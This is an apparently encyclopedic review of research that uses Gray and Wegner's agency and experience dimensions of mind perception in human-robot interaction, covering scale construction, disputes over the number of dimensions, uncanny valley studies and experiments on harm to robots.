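# Wegner's mind perception framework in human-robot interaction research

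## The agency and experience scale and how robot researchers use it

Mind perception means judging that something has mental capacities, whether or not it has them. People make these judgments about each other and about pets, gods, companies and machines. To measure how much mind people see in a machine, many researchers in human-robot interaction (HRI) borrowed a method from social psychology. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) concluded from a large online survey, reported in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, that people see minds along two dimensions. Agency is the perceived capacity to plan, act and exercise self-control. Experience is the perceived capacity to sense and feel, as in pain, fear or joy. Most people see an adult human as having plenty of both, and a robot as having some agency and almost no experience.

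Researchers now use the two scores to study why some robots look eerie, how people react when someone hurts a robot, and whom they blame when a robot fails. The scores measure what people attribute to robots, not whether any robot has a mind.

### How the 2007 survey worked

The survey ran on a public website, where 2,040 people completed 2,399 questionnaires. Eighteen versions of the questionnaire each covered one mental capacity, such as the capacity to feel pain, and six each covered a personal judgment, such as which character the respondent liked better. Each version showed thirteen characters in all 78 possible pairs, and the respondent compared the two in each pair on a five-point scale with "both equally" in the middle. Seven of the characters were living humans: a seven-week fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent.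 The others were a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. Respondents knew Kismet only from a photo and a few lines of text about a "sociable" robot that picks up social signals by sight and sound and answers with gaze, facial expression, posture and babble.

To get from these comparisons to dimensions, Gray and colleagues began by averaging. Each character appeared in 12 of the 78 pairs, and the mean of those ratings over all respondents showed how much of the capacity people saw in that character relative to the others. That gave a table of thirteen characters by eighteen capacities. They then correlated the capacities across the characters: if the characters that rank high on hunger also rank high on fear, hunger and fear correlate. The last step was a factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questionnaire items whose answers rise and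 fall together. (They used principal component analysis, a close relative.)

The capacities fell into two groups, experience and agency. Experience included eleven capacities: hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. Agency included seven: self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Experience accounted for 88% of the variance in the ratings and agency for 8%.

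Those two percentages describe the solution before rotation, the step in which the analyst turns the axes so that each capacity lines up with one factor as closely as possible. Each of the 18 capacities contributes one unit of variance, and before rotation the first factor captured 15.85 of the 18 units and the second 1.46. After rotation, the squared loadings (a loading is the correlation of a capacity with a factor) add up to about 48% of the variance for each factor, so agency accounts for about as much as experience. The 88% mostly reflects how much the thirteen characters differ in mind of any kind, from a dead woman to a living one.

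A few of the loadings show how sharply the capacities separate at the ends and how little they separate in the middle:

| Capacity | Loading on experience | Loading on agency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunger | .97 | .15 |
| Pain | .89 | .41 |
| Consciousness | .71 | .69 |
| Pride | .71 | .69 |
| Thought | .68 | .73 |
| Planning | .55 | .82 |
| Self-control | .18 | .97 |

According to Cucciniello, Sangiovanni and colleagues (2023) in *Mind Perception in HRI*, people rated the robot Kismet as having moderate agency, more than the dog, the frog and the chimpanzee, and it tied with God for the lowest experience score. Republicans saw less agency in Kismet than Democrats did, but this difference deserves little weight because it was one of 23 significant results among 234 such group comparisons, and chance alone would produce about a dozen.

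### Why the two dimensions matter morally

The six personal judgments connected the framework to morality. Four of them correlated positively with both dimensions (correlations between 0.38 and 0.72). The more agency or experience people saw in a character, the more they liked it, wanted to save it from destruction, wanted to make it happy and thought it had a soul.

Each of the other two judgments correlated strongly with only one dimension. Answers about which character would more deserve punishment if both had caused a person's death correlated 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. Answers about which character it would be more painful to harm correlated 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. Gray and colleagues tied this to an old distinction in ethics between moral agents, which can do right or wrong and be held responsible, and moral patients, which can be wronged or helped.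 On their reading, people treat a character as a moral agent to the extent that they see agency in it, and as a moral patient to the extent that they see experience.

This leads to two predictions about robots that later experimenters tested. People should blame a robot more if it seems to plan and decide, and they should be more reluctant to hurt it if it seems to feel. The survey could not test either prediction, because its correlations were based on only thirteen characters and it did not vary how much agency or experience Kismet appeared to have. The harm question was also only a rough measure of whether respondents thought a character had rights, because it asked how bad they would feel about harming it.

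### From comparing characters to rating one robot

HRI researchers rarely have thirteen characters to compare. More often they have one robot, or two versions of it, so they can replace the paired comparisons with direct questions, such as how capable the robot is of feeling pain. Participants answer on a numbered scale, and the researchers average the items for each dimension. Some studies keep all 18 items, while others use six (for example, memory, self-control and morality for agency, and hunger, fear and pleasure for experience) or only four. TU Berlin publishes mind perception scores for a wide range of individual robots, collected using standardized pictures and written definitions of agency and experience.

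Cucciniello and colleagues returned to comparison, but between two behaviours of one robot. Participants watched videos in which the humanoid robot Pepper gave a man a cognitive test. In the Friendly style, Pepper had yellow eyes and encouraged him. In the Authoritarian style, it had red eyes and reminded him that time was running out. In the Neutral style, it gave no spoken feedback. For each of the 18 capacities, participants had to choose which of two styles showed more of it.

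Of the 43 people who compared the Authoritarian and Neutral styles, 27 picked the Authoritarian robot as more capable of hunger. Probably few of them thought Pepper gets hungry, but they had to pick one of the two robots for every item. The two scores therefore always add up to the number of items, and the Authoritarian robot's average of 6.30 out of 11 on experience is high only relative to the Neutral robot's 4.70. After a correction for the number of tests, the two styles differed reliably only on personality and consciousness, and people picked the Authoritarian robot more often for both.

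The same problem affects comparisons of scores from different studies. Kismet's 2007 score is its rank among thirteen characters, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The lowest experience score therefore means that participants attributed less experience to Kismet than to a frog, though they may still have attributed some. A direct rating of 2 out of 7 involves no comparison with other characters, and we don't know what participants imagine a 7 to be.

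The choice of items also affects the scores. Including hunger lowers a robot's experience score, so a researcher who sensibly leaves it out will report more experience for the same machine. The word "sense" in the usual definition can raise the score, because anyone who takes it to mean detecting light or heat will grant it to a robot with a camera, although none of the 18 original items is about perception. Scores can show that one robot ranks above another within a study, or that a rating changed after some event, but they can't show which of two robots in different laboratories has more perceived experience unless both laboratories used the same items, scale and comparison.

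### The dispute over the number of dimensions

Critics have also questioned whether agency and experience are the right groups. In *Varieties of experience*, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2016) argued that the 2007 table contained too little data to expect more than one dimension to appear. It had thirteen observations for eighteen variables, while guidelines for this kind of analysis recommend many more observations than variables.

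Their deeper objection is to the averaging. Respondents in the 2007 study judged one capacity at a time, so the analysis never used any one person's view of how joy and pain go together. Suppose people disagree about robots, and those who think a robot can feel pain also think it can feel hunger, but not pride. That pattern would show that people distinguish bodily feelings from social emotions, but averaging over very different characters hides it. Kismet comes out low on pain, hunger and pride, and the adult woman high on all three, so the three look like a single capacity.

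Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, therefore reversed the task and had each participant rate one character on 40 capacities, from 0 to 6. In the first study, 200 people rated a beetle and 205 rated a robot, because opinions about both differ enough to show which capacities people attribute together. The same three factors emerged in this study, a repeat of it, a version in which each person rated both characters instead of one, and a fourth study with 21 characters ranging from a stapler to an adult human. The researchers named the factors body (hunger, pain, fear), heart (pride, guilt, telling right from wrong, self-restraint) and mind (remembering, seeing, communicating, working toward a goal).

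Participants did not treat either agency or experience as a single unit. They readily granted robots some abilities that could be classed as experience, such as seeing and sensing temperature, but denied them several that belong with agency, such as free will and telling right from wrong. A robot's "moderate agency" can therefore be an average that includes both abilities people grant it and ones they deny it.

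Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, also found three dimensions, but different ones. He noted that in the 2007 results, consciousness and pride fit both factors about equally well, and that agency oddly combined memory with morality. In his first study, 148 students each rated one of 16 targets on 28 capacities. He chose the number of factors by parallel analysis, which repeatedly shuffles the data and keeps only factors larger than chance would produce. This left three factors. Affect covers bodily feeling and emotion. Moral and mental regulation covers values, shame, deliberation and choice. Reality interaction covers perceiving, knowing, remembering and communicating.

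The result held when Malle widened the list to 54 items and asked about an adult, a toddler, a cat and a home care robot, but it changed when he asked what capacities people would *like* a robot to have. In the last sample asked this question, affect split into pleasant and unpleasant feelings, and moral capacities split from social ones, giving five factors. His 20-item questionnaire can be scored using either set of factors.

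Four studies from 2022 support a single dimension of mind perception, running from no mind to a highly developed one. The HRI Scale Database lists the resulting scale as *Unidimensional Mind Perception* (2025). Students each rated 40 or more targets, including rocks, institutions, animals and people, on every capacity. The researchers used nine statistical methods to choose the number of dimensions. Nearly all of them indicated one, which explained between 80% and 85% of the variance.

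This conflicts with the 2007 result less than it seems to. In 2007, the first factor explained 88% of the variance before rotation, so both teams found much the same pattern and disagreed about whether the remaining variance justified a separate dimension. The 2022 analysis also averaged over participants before extracting dimensions, so it is open to the same objection as the original. With only six to nine capacities per study, it also had little chance of detecting finer distinctions, a limit the researchers acknowledge.

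Two further studies by Weisman and colleagues provide the best evidence on where the disagreement comes from. They repeated the 2007 comparisons with 248 people and found the same two dimensions. Then they ran the comparisons with their own 40 capacities and 549 people, and again found something close to agency and experience. The longer list didn't change the result, so the disagreement must come from the task. People produce two dimensions when they compare characters and three when they rate many capacities of one character. Weisman and colleagues suggest that both structures are real, and that people use one to tell beings apart and the other to think about what goes on inside a mind.

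That is a fair argument for keeping two dimensions in much of HRI, where the question is often how a robot compares with a person or another robot. The moral correlations also support keeping two, since a single scale of mind cannot separate how much a character deserves punishment from how painful it would be to harm it. Similar splits also appear under other names. Malle's affect is close to experience, and his other two factors correlate with each other (0.42 in the first study), as expected if both are parts of agency. *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life*, a study of what US adults think about the minds of infants and children, found extra factors for social connection and negative feeling, but every solution the researchers examined separated bodily sensation from cognition and self-control.

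The case is weaker when a study focuses on one particular capacity. A researcher who wants to know whether people think a robot understands right and wrong learns little from an agency score that combines morality with memory. The HRI Scale Database, which rates questionnaires against a list of guidelines, gives the 2007 scale 69 out of 100, the Weisman scale 85 and the one-dimensional scale 62. These ratings measure only how well each scale meets the guidelines, so they can't be used to decide how many dimensions there are.

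The 18 items do not always group into the same two factors. In a 2023 experiment, 48 Japanese participants rated a human, a robot and a computer on all the items after playing a money game with each. The two resulting factors were much like the originals, except that morality had moved from agency to experience. Pride, embarrassment, personality and rage had already switched factors in Weisman and colleagues' replication. In a 2024 experiment on harm to robots, the ratings first produced three factors, and the researchers then forced two. Pain and fear stayed with experience, and planning and memory with agency, in all the two-factor solutions whose items are described here, so those four are safer choices for a short questionnaire than morality or pride. Leaving out morality is a drawback, however, because many researchers use the scale for the link between agency and blame.

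### Is a rating a belief?

Someone who gives a robot 6 out of 7 for remembering things may mean only that it stores data. In *It feels, therefore it is*, Koban and Banks (2024) reanalysed six studies, with 967 participants in total, that make it possible to check whether people who give such ratings also say the robot has a mind. In each study, participants rated the same humanoid robot, introduced as Ray and run by a hidden operator, on Malle's 20 items and answered yes or no to whether Ray had a mind. Roughly half of the participants said yes.

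Perceived feeling best predicted whether participants said the robot had a mind. With the other two scales held constant, each extra point on the seven-point affect scale multiplied the odds of a yes by 1.76. The figure was 1.40 for reality interaction and 1.08 for social and moral capacities, the latter indistinguishable from no effect. Yet participants rated Ray higher on reality interaction, with averages between 4.6 and 5.5, than on affect, with averages between 2.6 and 3.7. A high agency score for a robot is therefore poor evidence that participants believe it has a mind.

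The direction of the link is still unclear. Koban and Banks note that people may infer a mind from signs of feeling, or may quickly decide that the robot has a mind and then adjust their ratings to match. Both measures were self-reports collected after the encounter. Acarturk and Urgen criticize the field's reliance on written scenarios, images and videos. They tested responses to a humanoid robot and a human in real time with an implicit measure, one that does not require people to state an opinion. Implicit measures and self-reports may disagree, because people may treat a machine as if it has a mind while interacting with it but deny that it has one when asked.

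Researchers still use the 2007 items. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) discuss both three-factor models but choose agency and experience, citing their ties to responsibility and to the capacity to be harmed. Their 46 participants, recruited at places such as fairs and a museum, chatted for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jackie, which had an avatar but no robot body. Before the chat, they rated AI in general at 4.24 out of 7 on agency and 2.31 on experience. Afterwards, they rated Jackie at 3.92 and 2.29.

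Half of the participants had read a description of Jackie as having a mind, and the other half had read one describing it as mindless programming. The wording did not significantly affect how much their ratings changed. Their prior beliefs mattered more. Those who already attributed more experience to AI saw Jackie as a better candidate for feeling close to and in step with, while those who attributed more agency to AI thought Jackie was more likely to inspire or improve them. If this holds up in a larger sample, it is another reason to keep the two scores separate.

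## Robot appearance and the uncanny valley

In 1970 Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as they look more human, until the robots look almost human and become unnerving. He called this dip in liking the uncanny valley. Later researchers attributed it to odd facial features, reminders of death, or doubt about whether the figure is a person or a machine. In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) focused instead on the mind that people see in the robot. They argued that a humanlike face leads people to attribute experience to a machine, and that people are unnerved by a machine that seems to feel but should not be bothered by one that only plans and acts.

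### A robot's face and a computer with feelings

Gray and Wegner recruited 120 people at subway stations and campus dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Each watched 12 seconds of video of Kaspar, a robot with a humanlike face from the University of Hertfordshire. One group saw Kaspar from the front, and the other saw it from behind, where only wiring and electrical parts showed. Participants then used 5-point scales to rate how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt, and how able the robot was to feel pain and fear (experience) and to plan actions and exercise self-control (agency).

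Average unease was 1.77 for the front view and 1.32 for the back. Ratings of experience were also higher for the front view (1.71 against 1.30), but ratings of agency hardly differed (1.87 against 2.00). People who attributed more experience to Kaspar felt more uneasy, while agency ratings did not predict unease. Gray and Wegner also ran a mediation test, which checks whether one variable could affect another through a third. The result was consistent with the idea that the face raised unease partly by raising perceived experience.

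The second experiment did not show a face. Forty-five people read about a machine called the Delta-Cray supercomputer. In one version, it was like a normal computer but much more powerful. In another, it could plan ahead, control itself and act independently. In the third, it could feel hunger, fear and other emotions. Unease averaged 1.22 for the powerful computer, 1.36 for the one that could plan and 3.27 for the one that could feel.

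In the third experiment, 44 people read about a man who was described as normal, unable to plan or unable to feel. They found the man who could not feel the most unnerving, rating him 2.88, compared with 1.98 for the man who could not plan and 1.88 for the normal man. Gray and Wegner concluded that people expect humans to have experience and machines to lack it, and are disturbed when either expectation is violated.

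The proposed explanation is that these robots violate people's expectation that machines cannot feel. People tend to think of feeling as a fixed part of being human, which a change of appearance cannot add or remove. A robot whose eyes seem to express emotion conflicts with this belief because its face suggests that it can feel. Agency creates less conflict because people already know machines that act on their own.

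### Weak points in the 2012 experiments

The Kaspar experiment is weak evidence for this mechanism. Even among participants who saw the robot from the front, average unease was below 2 on a scale where 1 means "not at all", and most participants doubted that Kaspar could feel anything. The experimenters knew which video each participant was watching, which could have affected how they behaved. The two videos also differed in more than human likeness, since a person filmed from behind would also show less feeling but would not seem more mechanical. Two views of one robot also cannot demonstrate an uncanny valley, because showing that liking falls and then recovers requires at least three degrees of human likeness.

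The mediation test doesn't establish that attributing feeling to the robot made participants uneasy. They gave both ratings in the same sitting, so their unease might have led them to attribute more feeling to the robot.

The supercomputer experiment fixes several of these problems. Gray and Wegner assigned the level of experience at random, the experimenters did not know which description each participant received, and the effect was far larger. The description of feelings raised experience ratings by 3.5 points, while the description of planning raised agency ratings by only 2.1, but this gap seems too small to explain the difference in unease. If agency were as unnerving as experience, point for point, the planning computer should have raised unease by about 1.25, but it raised it by only 0.14. A harder problem is that participants were told the computer had feelings, so their unease is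 little evidence about whether a robot's face makes people believe that it has feelings.

Evidence that people expect machines to lack experience in particular is mixed. Gray and Wegner asked a separate group of 28 people how well words for agency and experience characterize typical humans and typical computers. Humans scored much higher on both, by about the same margin. Gray and Wegner used this result to rule out that experience words are simply more "human" words. Yet if people expected machines to lack experience in particular, the gap should have been wider for experience than for agency. Gray and Wegner answer that explicit ratings differ from deeper emotional expectations, and they cite an unpublished test in which people associated the human mind more strongly with experience words. The gap between Kismet's agency and experience scores in the 2007 survey is better evidence for their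 view.

Gray and Wegner wanted to see their findings repeated with a variety of humanlike robots, and they accepted that facial features, category confusion and threat avoidance also contribute to the uncanny valley. They also pointed out that monkeys show a similar reaction, looking less at realistic synthetic monkey faces than at real or crude ones, so perceived mind cannot be the whole cause.

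### Three faces on one healthcare robot

Wegner also co-authored an experiment that removed the difference in viewpoint and put people in a room with the robot. In *Robots with Display Screens* (Broadbent, Kumar and colleagues, 2013), 30 people at the University of Auckland met a Peoplebot, a wheeled robot with a screen, a loudspeaker and a blood pressure cuff. Each person met it three times, and the order of the meetings varied. Each time the robot rolled in, asked how they were, explained how to put on the cuff, read out the result and left.

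The three versions of the robot differed only in what the screen showed. The humanlike face was an animated 3D head based on a photograph of a male student, with the hair removed. The silver face had the same shape and animation, but its skin was metallic and its eyes were blank holes. The third version showed the words "healthcare robot" instead of a face.

After each meeting, participants rated the robot's capacity to think, recognize emotions and communicate (agency), and to feel pleasure, feel pain and be conscious (experience). Both faces scored higher than the blank screen on both dimensions, and the humanlike face did not differ reliably from the silver one on either. The other ratings separated the faces more clearly:

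| | No face | Silver face | Humanlike face |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How humanlike (0–100) | 21.7 | 39.2 | 49.4 |
| How alive (0–100) | 20.5 | 31.3 | 40.6 |
| How eerie the face looked (0–100) | not asked | 54.5 | 39.7 |
| People who liked it best | 9 | 3 | 18 |

The humanlike face was clearly less eerie than the silver one, and most people liked it best. If perceived experience makes a robot eerie, the humanlike face should have been at least as eerie. People who attributed more experience to a given face did not find it eerier, either. The correlation between the two ratings was almost exactly zero for the silver face and −0.21 for the humanlike one. The correlations between agency and eeriness were also not statistically significant. With 30 people, a correlation must reach about 0.36 to be significant, so the study could have missed a modest link, but the correlation for the humanlike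 face was negative, and Gray and Wegner predicted a positive one. Blood pressure, which the researchers had expected to rise with unease, did not differ between the three versions.

Broadbent and colleagues offered several reasons for the conflict with the Kaspar result. They used a different robot, and their participants each saw every version, always from the front, and interacted with it in person instead of watching a video. Gray and Wegner's 2012 experience items were pain and fear, while Broadbent and colleagues asked about pain, pleasure and consciousness. People may find a machine that feels fear more disturbing than one that feels pleasure, though neither experiment tested this. Gray and Wegner also asked people how uneasy they felt, whereas Broadbent and colleagues asked how eerie the face looked.

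Broadbent and colleagues suggested that an apparent lack of warmth matters more to eeriness than the capacity to feel. People who found the humanlike face eerier also judged the robot less sociable, amiable and trustworthy, with correlations of just over −0.5 for each. None of these correlations was significant for the silver face, which was the eerier of the two, so a lack of warmth is not a good explanation of why it unsettled people.

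Their other suggestion, that the silver face gave conflicting signs of being human and being artificial, fits better. One participant described it as "enough humanlike that the silver appearance becomes creepy." This explanation still involves a violated expectation, but it doesn't require the viewer to think the machine can feel. The blank eye holes are a simpler possible explanation, and the researchers conceded that the holes may have been a poor way to simplify the eyes.

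### Robots that people only read about

When people read about a robot's mind instead of inferring it from a face, the link between experience and eeriness is more consistent. In *The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine*, Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) ran four online experiments using short scenarios about a new generation of robots. Participants rated a robot that could feel as eerier than one that could plan and control itself, as Gray and Wegner would expect. But they also rated the planning robot as eerier than a robot presented as a tool. Gray and Wegner had found no such difference for their supercomputer, though with about 15 people reading each description, they could have detected only a large one. Agency therefore also seems to unsettle people, but less than experience does.

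The differences shrank when the robot was going to work in nursing. The expectancy account can explain this if people expect anyone in a caring job to have feelings, but a useful purpose might also make any robot less threatening. The pattern was the same whether the robot was described as male or female.

Researchers disagree about how much of this carries over to robots that people can see. Jang, Lee and Song (2026), in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation*, summarize a 2024 meta-regression by MacDorman, a statistical comparison of results across many studies. MacDorman found that a robot's physical appearance often affected eeriness more than the experience people attributed to it, and that written descriptions of experience had a negligible effect when people could also see the robot. On the other side, Jang and colleagues cite a 2017 virtual reality experiment by Stein and Ohler, in which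 empathic characters seemed eerier when participants believed that an autonomous AI controlled them than when they believed a human did, although the characters looked equally human and attractive. So beliefs about a mind can still matter when people can see a body, but short written descriptions are a weak way to create those beliefs.

### Whether behaviour matters more than looks

A robot's actions may do more than its appearance to make people perceive a mind in it. Saltık, Erdil and Urgen (2021), in *Mind perception and social robots*, showed people videos of two robots, one metallic and one humanlike, performing the same kinds of action. Appearance affected neither agency nor experience ratings, but the robots scored higher on agency when they communicated in words or gestures or depicted a biological need than when they handled an object.

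*Mind Perception at Play* (Pekçetin, Evsen and colleagues, 2024) reports a live experiment from the same research group. The 160 participants faced a screen that turned transparent for six seconds at a time to reveal either the robot Pepper or a human actor. The performer did either a communicative action, such as waving, saluting or blowing a kiss, or a noncommunicative one, such as jogging, driving or drinking. After each action, participants chose "high" or "low" for agency or experience. Communicative actions received more "high" answers for experience but not for agency, the reverse of the video result.

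Part of the disagreement may come from how the two teams classified the actions. The live experiment treated drinking as noncommunicative, whereas in the video experiment an action depicting a biological need raised perceived agency, as did communication. The live comparison also combined answers about Pepper with answers about the human actor, so it doesn't isolate how waving affects people's perception of a robot. Both experiments suggest that actions change how much mind people perceive, but together they don't establish whether the change is in agency or experience.

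Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues (2020), in *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, found that such effects can fade when people interact with a robot in person. They used the humanoid robot NAO and averaged the 2007 items into a single mind score. In an online experiment with 77 people, a text that portrayed NAO as having more of a mind raised the score. In another with 62 people, a video of NAO behaving sociably (nodding, waving, varying its phrases and looking at its partner) also raised it. Then 99 students read one of the texts and played a puzzle game with a sociable or an unsociable NAO in the laboratory. Neither the text nor the behaviour had a significant effect.

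The researchers tentatively suggest that a real encounter gives people so many cues that any single one counts for less. But the results are also compatible with behaviour having the same effect in both settings. Sociable behaviour raised the average score from 1.79 to 2.39 out of 5 in the videos and from 2.31 to 2.50 in the laboratory, but when the researchers tested whether the effects were weaker in person than online, neither difference was statistically significant. The video result also excludes 170 of the 232 people, who failed the attention checks. Because every participant saw the same model of robot, the experiments can suggest that behaviour loses influence in person, but they can't show whether appearance loses less.

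*I saw it on YouTube!* (Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel, 2020) makes the boldest claim for behaviour, concluding that a robot's function matters more than its form. In the study, 160 people each watched one online video of Atlas, a humanoid robot made by Boston Dynamics; Spot, the company's four-legged, doglike robot; or a Roomba vacuum cleaner. Some of the Atlas and Spot videos showed a person hitting or pushing the robot. When the videos showed no such treatment, viewers rated Spot as more conscious than Atlas, although Atlas looks far more human. Küster and colleagues attributed this to Spot's unexpectedly skilful behaviour, such as opening a door.

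The videos do not fully support that conclusion, because Spot and Atlas differed in both appearance and behavior, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. As the researchers noted, Spot also looks like a dog, an animal that people readily credit with emotions and a personality. This resemblance may explain its higher rating.

The same experiment fits less well with the idea that human likeness makes robots uncanny. After the video, participants rated how strongly they associated robots in general with words such as "scary", "strange" and "dangerous". Discomfort on a 9-point scale averaged 4.64 after Spot, 4.22 after Atlas and 3.13 after the Roomba. Küster and colleagues had expected Atlas to score highest. The averages for Spot and Atlas include the videos with hitting and pushing, which may have added to the discomfort, and the Roomba was also the most familiar robot. Still,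 a robot can apparently make people uncomfortable without looking like a person.

### Humanlike looks with humanlike talk

Chatbots can now describe feelings of their own, so researchers can test more directly how appearance and an apparent inner life combine. Jang and colleagues had 193 Korean university students take part in a scripted text session with an AI counsellor called Cure, pictured as either a faceless robotic device or a woman in a photograph. In the version without self-disclosure, Cure presented a problem such as academic stress as a general fact. In the low-disclosure version, it described the feelings of students it had counselled. In the high-disclosure version, it described the feelings as its own, with lines such as "I have also felt held back by high expectations." A separate group of 41 people attributed more experience to Cure at each higher level of self-disclosure.

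The same words had different effects depending on the picture. The students' ratings of how close they felt to Cure, out of 7, show it best:

| Cure's picture | No disclosure | Low disclosure | High disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robotic device | 3.25 | 4.21 | 3.45 |
| Photograph of a woman | 2.90 | 3.35 | 4.11 |

Trust in the human-looking counsellor also rose with disclosure, from 3.19 to 4.26. Trust in the machine-looking one was highest at low disclosure, but the differences between levels were not reliable. Students judged the deep disclosures no more inappropriate than the other messages, whichever picture they saw.

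Jang and colleagues explain the drop for the robotic device through Gray and Wegner's account, in which a machine that claims deep feelings violates what people expect of machines. But the students knew that both counsellors were AI. If people object to feelings in anything they know to be a machine, high disclosure should have caused a drop for both counsellors, and a larger one for the counsellor with a human face, which adds to the impression of a mind. The drop occurred only when the picture looked like a machine. This result is closer to the conflicting-cues explanation of the silver face, in which people expect the parts of an agent to match and care less about what it really is.

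Problems with the experiment make even this reading uncertain. The low and high versions differed in whose feelings Cure described as well as in depth. In the low version Cure reported what students had told it, which a counselling program could truthfully do. In the high version it claimed to have struggled with high expectations itself, which is hard to believe, so the drop may reflect disbelief. The peak at low disclosure also comes from the one group from which the researchers removed 21 people, after an unusual burst of responses from students who differed from the rest of the sample.

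The pictures did not work as intended either. Overall, students rated the counsellor with the robotic picture as more natural and humanlike than the one with the photograph (3.54 against 3.09), perhaps because a real woman's face made the scripted chat seem fake. The study used only one picture of each kind, so the result may depend on those two images. Jang and colleagues did not measure eeriness, so the students who felt less close to the machine-looking counsellor may have found it unnerving or simply not believed it.

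## What people see in a robot that is harmed or helped

The mind people see in a robot depends partly on how others treat it. Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013), in *The Harm-Made Mind*, asked people to read about George, a complex social robot that could detect and show emotions such as happiness and fear. In one version, George's caretaker regularly oils its circuits. In the other, the caretaker regularly stabs a scalpel into its sensors because he envies the robot's creator. People who read about the stabbing rated George as more capable of feeling pain and saw more mind in it generally.

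Ward and colleagues called this effect the harm-made mind. They also found it with a corpse and with a patient in a persistent vegetative state whose nurse deliberately unplugged the food supply. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*, participants credited the victims with hunger, emotions, self-control and planning as well as pain. This is surprising because stabbing a robot's sensor provides no evidence that the robot can plan.

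### Why a wrong would need a victim

The proposed mechanism, called dyadic completion, rests on the assumption that people understand any moral act through a template with two roles, a moral agent who acts intentionally and a moral patient who is affected by the act. Richardson's stabbing is clearly intentional and seems wrong, so he fills the first role, and George is the obvious candidate for the second. Readers therefore attribute to George the capacity to feel pain, which a victim must have, and then other mental capacities. People usually assume that a being has moral standing because it has a mind, but on this account they can also attribute a mind to a being because they see it as having moral standing.

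The account predicts that accidental harm will raise perceived mind less than deliberate harm does, because an accident has no intentional agent. Ward and colleagues found that unintentional harm did not have the same effect.

Ward and colleagues' fifth experiment found the opposite effect when the victim clearly had a mind. Participants read about Sharon, an ordinary conscious adult, whose boss either physically abused her or behaved normally. Those who read about the abuse attributed less mind and less capacity for pain to her. This fits earlier research on dehumanization, which means denying a person or thing human qualities such as feeling. The researchers concluded that harm leads people to attribute more mind to victims who seem to have little, but less to victims who have a full one.

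### Two larger replications

In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (2024), Wieringa, Müller and colleagues repeated the George experiment with 429 people and then with 677, and preregistered their hypotheses and analyses. They suspected that the original text had inflated the effect by giving George "surprising emotional capabilities", so half of their participants read that description and the other half read that George had no emotional abilities.

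The second experiment also changed the plot, because readers could take the robot's creator to be the real victim if Richardson stabs George out of envy. In the new version, Richardson is the creator. He is bored by the work of keeping George running and knows that he is harming the robot.

Participants rated George's capacity for pain and its other mental capacities from 1 (strongly disagree that it has the capacity) to 7 (strongly agree):

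| Experiment and version of George | Pain, harmed | Pain, maintained | Overall mind, harmed | Overall mind, maintained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First, simulates emotions | 2.95 | 2.61 | 3.76 | 3.82 |
| First, no emotional abilities | 2.09 | 1.84 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| Second, simulates emotions | 2.73 | 2.14 | 3.39 | 3.58 |
| Second, no emotional abilities | 1.57 | 1.34 | 2.17 | 2.00 |

Harm raised the pain rating in all four comparisons, but every average stayed well below the midpoint of 4, and most participants still denied that George could feel pain. The effect was roughly 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second, both below the smallest effect that Ward and colleagues had reported, 0.38. Describing George as having simulated emotions raised the pain rating more than harm did, by about 0.8 points in the first experiment and 1.0 in the second.

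Wieringa and colleagues had also expected harm to have a larger effect on the George that simulated emotions. In the second experiment, the effect was 0.59 points for that version and 0.23 for the other, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data were about four times as likely under a model in which harm affected both versions equally.

The moral judgments are harder to reconcile with dyadic completion. On a scale from 1 (extremely wrong) to 7 (extremely right), participants rated the stabbing 2.33 in the first experiment and 2.72 in the second, and rated the maintenance just over 5 in both. Whether George simulated emotions made no reliable difference. So people condemned the stabbing even when they were nearly sure that the robot could not feel it. They also rated Richardson as much less helpful and caring in general when he stabbed George. This suggests that they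 may also have condemned him because someone who enjoys or indulges in cruelty seems a bad person, whether or not there is a victim. Defenders of dyadic completion can reply that the process is quick and automatic, and that a questionnaire records only what remains after people have had time to think.

Another weakness of the comparison is that oiling a robot's circuits is a form of care, which may also raise perceived mind. Wieringa and colleagues think this is unlikely to have affected their results, but they recommend adding a version in which Richardson does nothing to the robot.

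### Seeing and denying a mind at once

Ward and colleagues found that harm raised George's perceived mind as a whole, but the last two columns of the table show no such rise. Wieringa and colleagues argue that harm did raise perceived mind and that something else cancelled the increase. They base this on a mediation analysis, which divides the total effect of harm into an indirect effect that passes through perceived pain and a direct effect that does not.

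In the first experiment, harm raised the pain rating by about 0.3 points. People who rated George one point higher on pain also rated it a little under half a point higher on mind. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of +0.13. The direct effect was −0.18: among people who gave George the same pain rating, those who had read about the stabbing attributed 0.18 points less mind to George than those who had read about the oiling. The total effect is 0.13 − 0.18 = −0.05. In the second experiment, it is 0.20 − 0.21 = −0.01. Both indirect effects and both direct effects were statistically significant, but neither total was. In separate analyses of the two dimensions, the negative direct effect was reliable for experience but not for agency.

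Wieringa and colleagues read this as people seeing a mind in the harmed robot and denying it one at the same time. They offer three possible reasons for the denial:

- People may deny the robot a mind to justify what happened to it, as many meat eaters do with animals.
- They may react automatically to a victim and then reason that George is only a machine.
- They may find a robot that responds to emotions eerie, and deny its mind to feel less uneasy.

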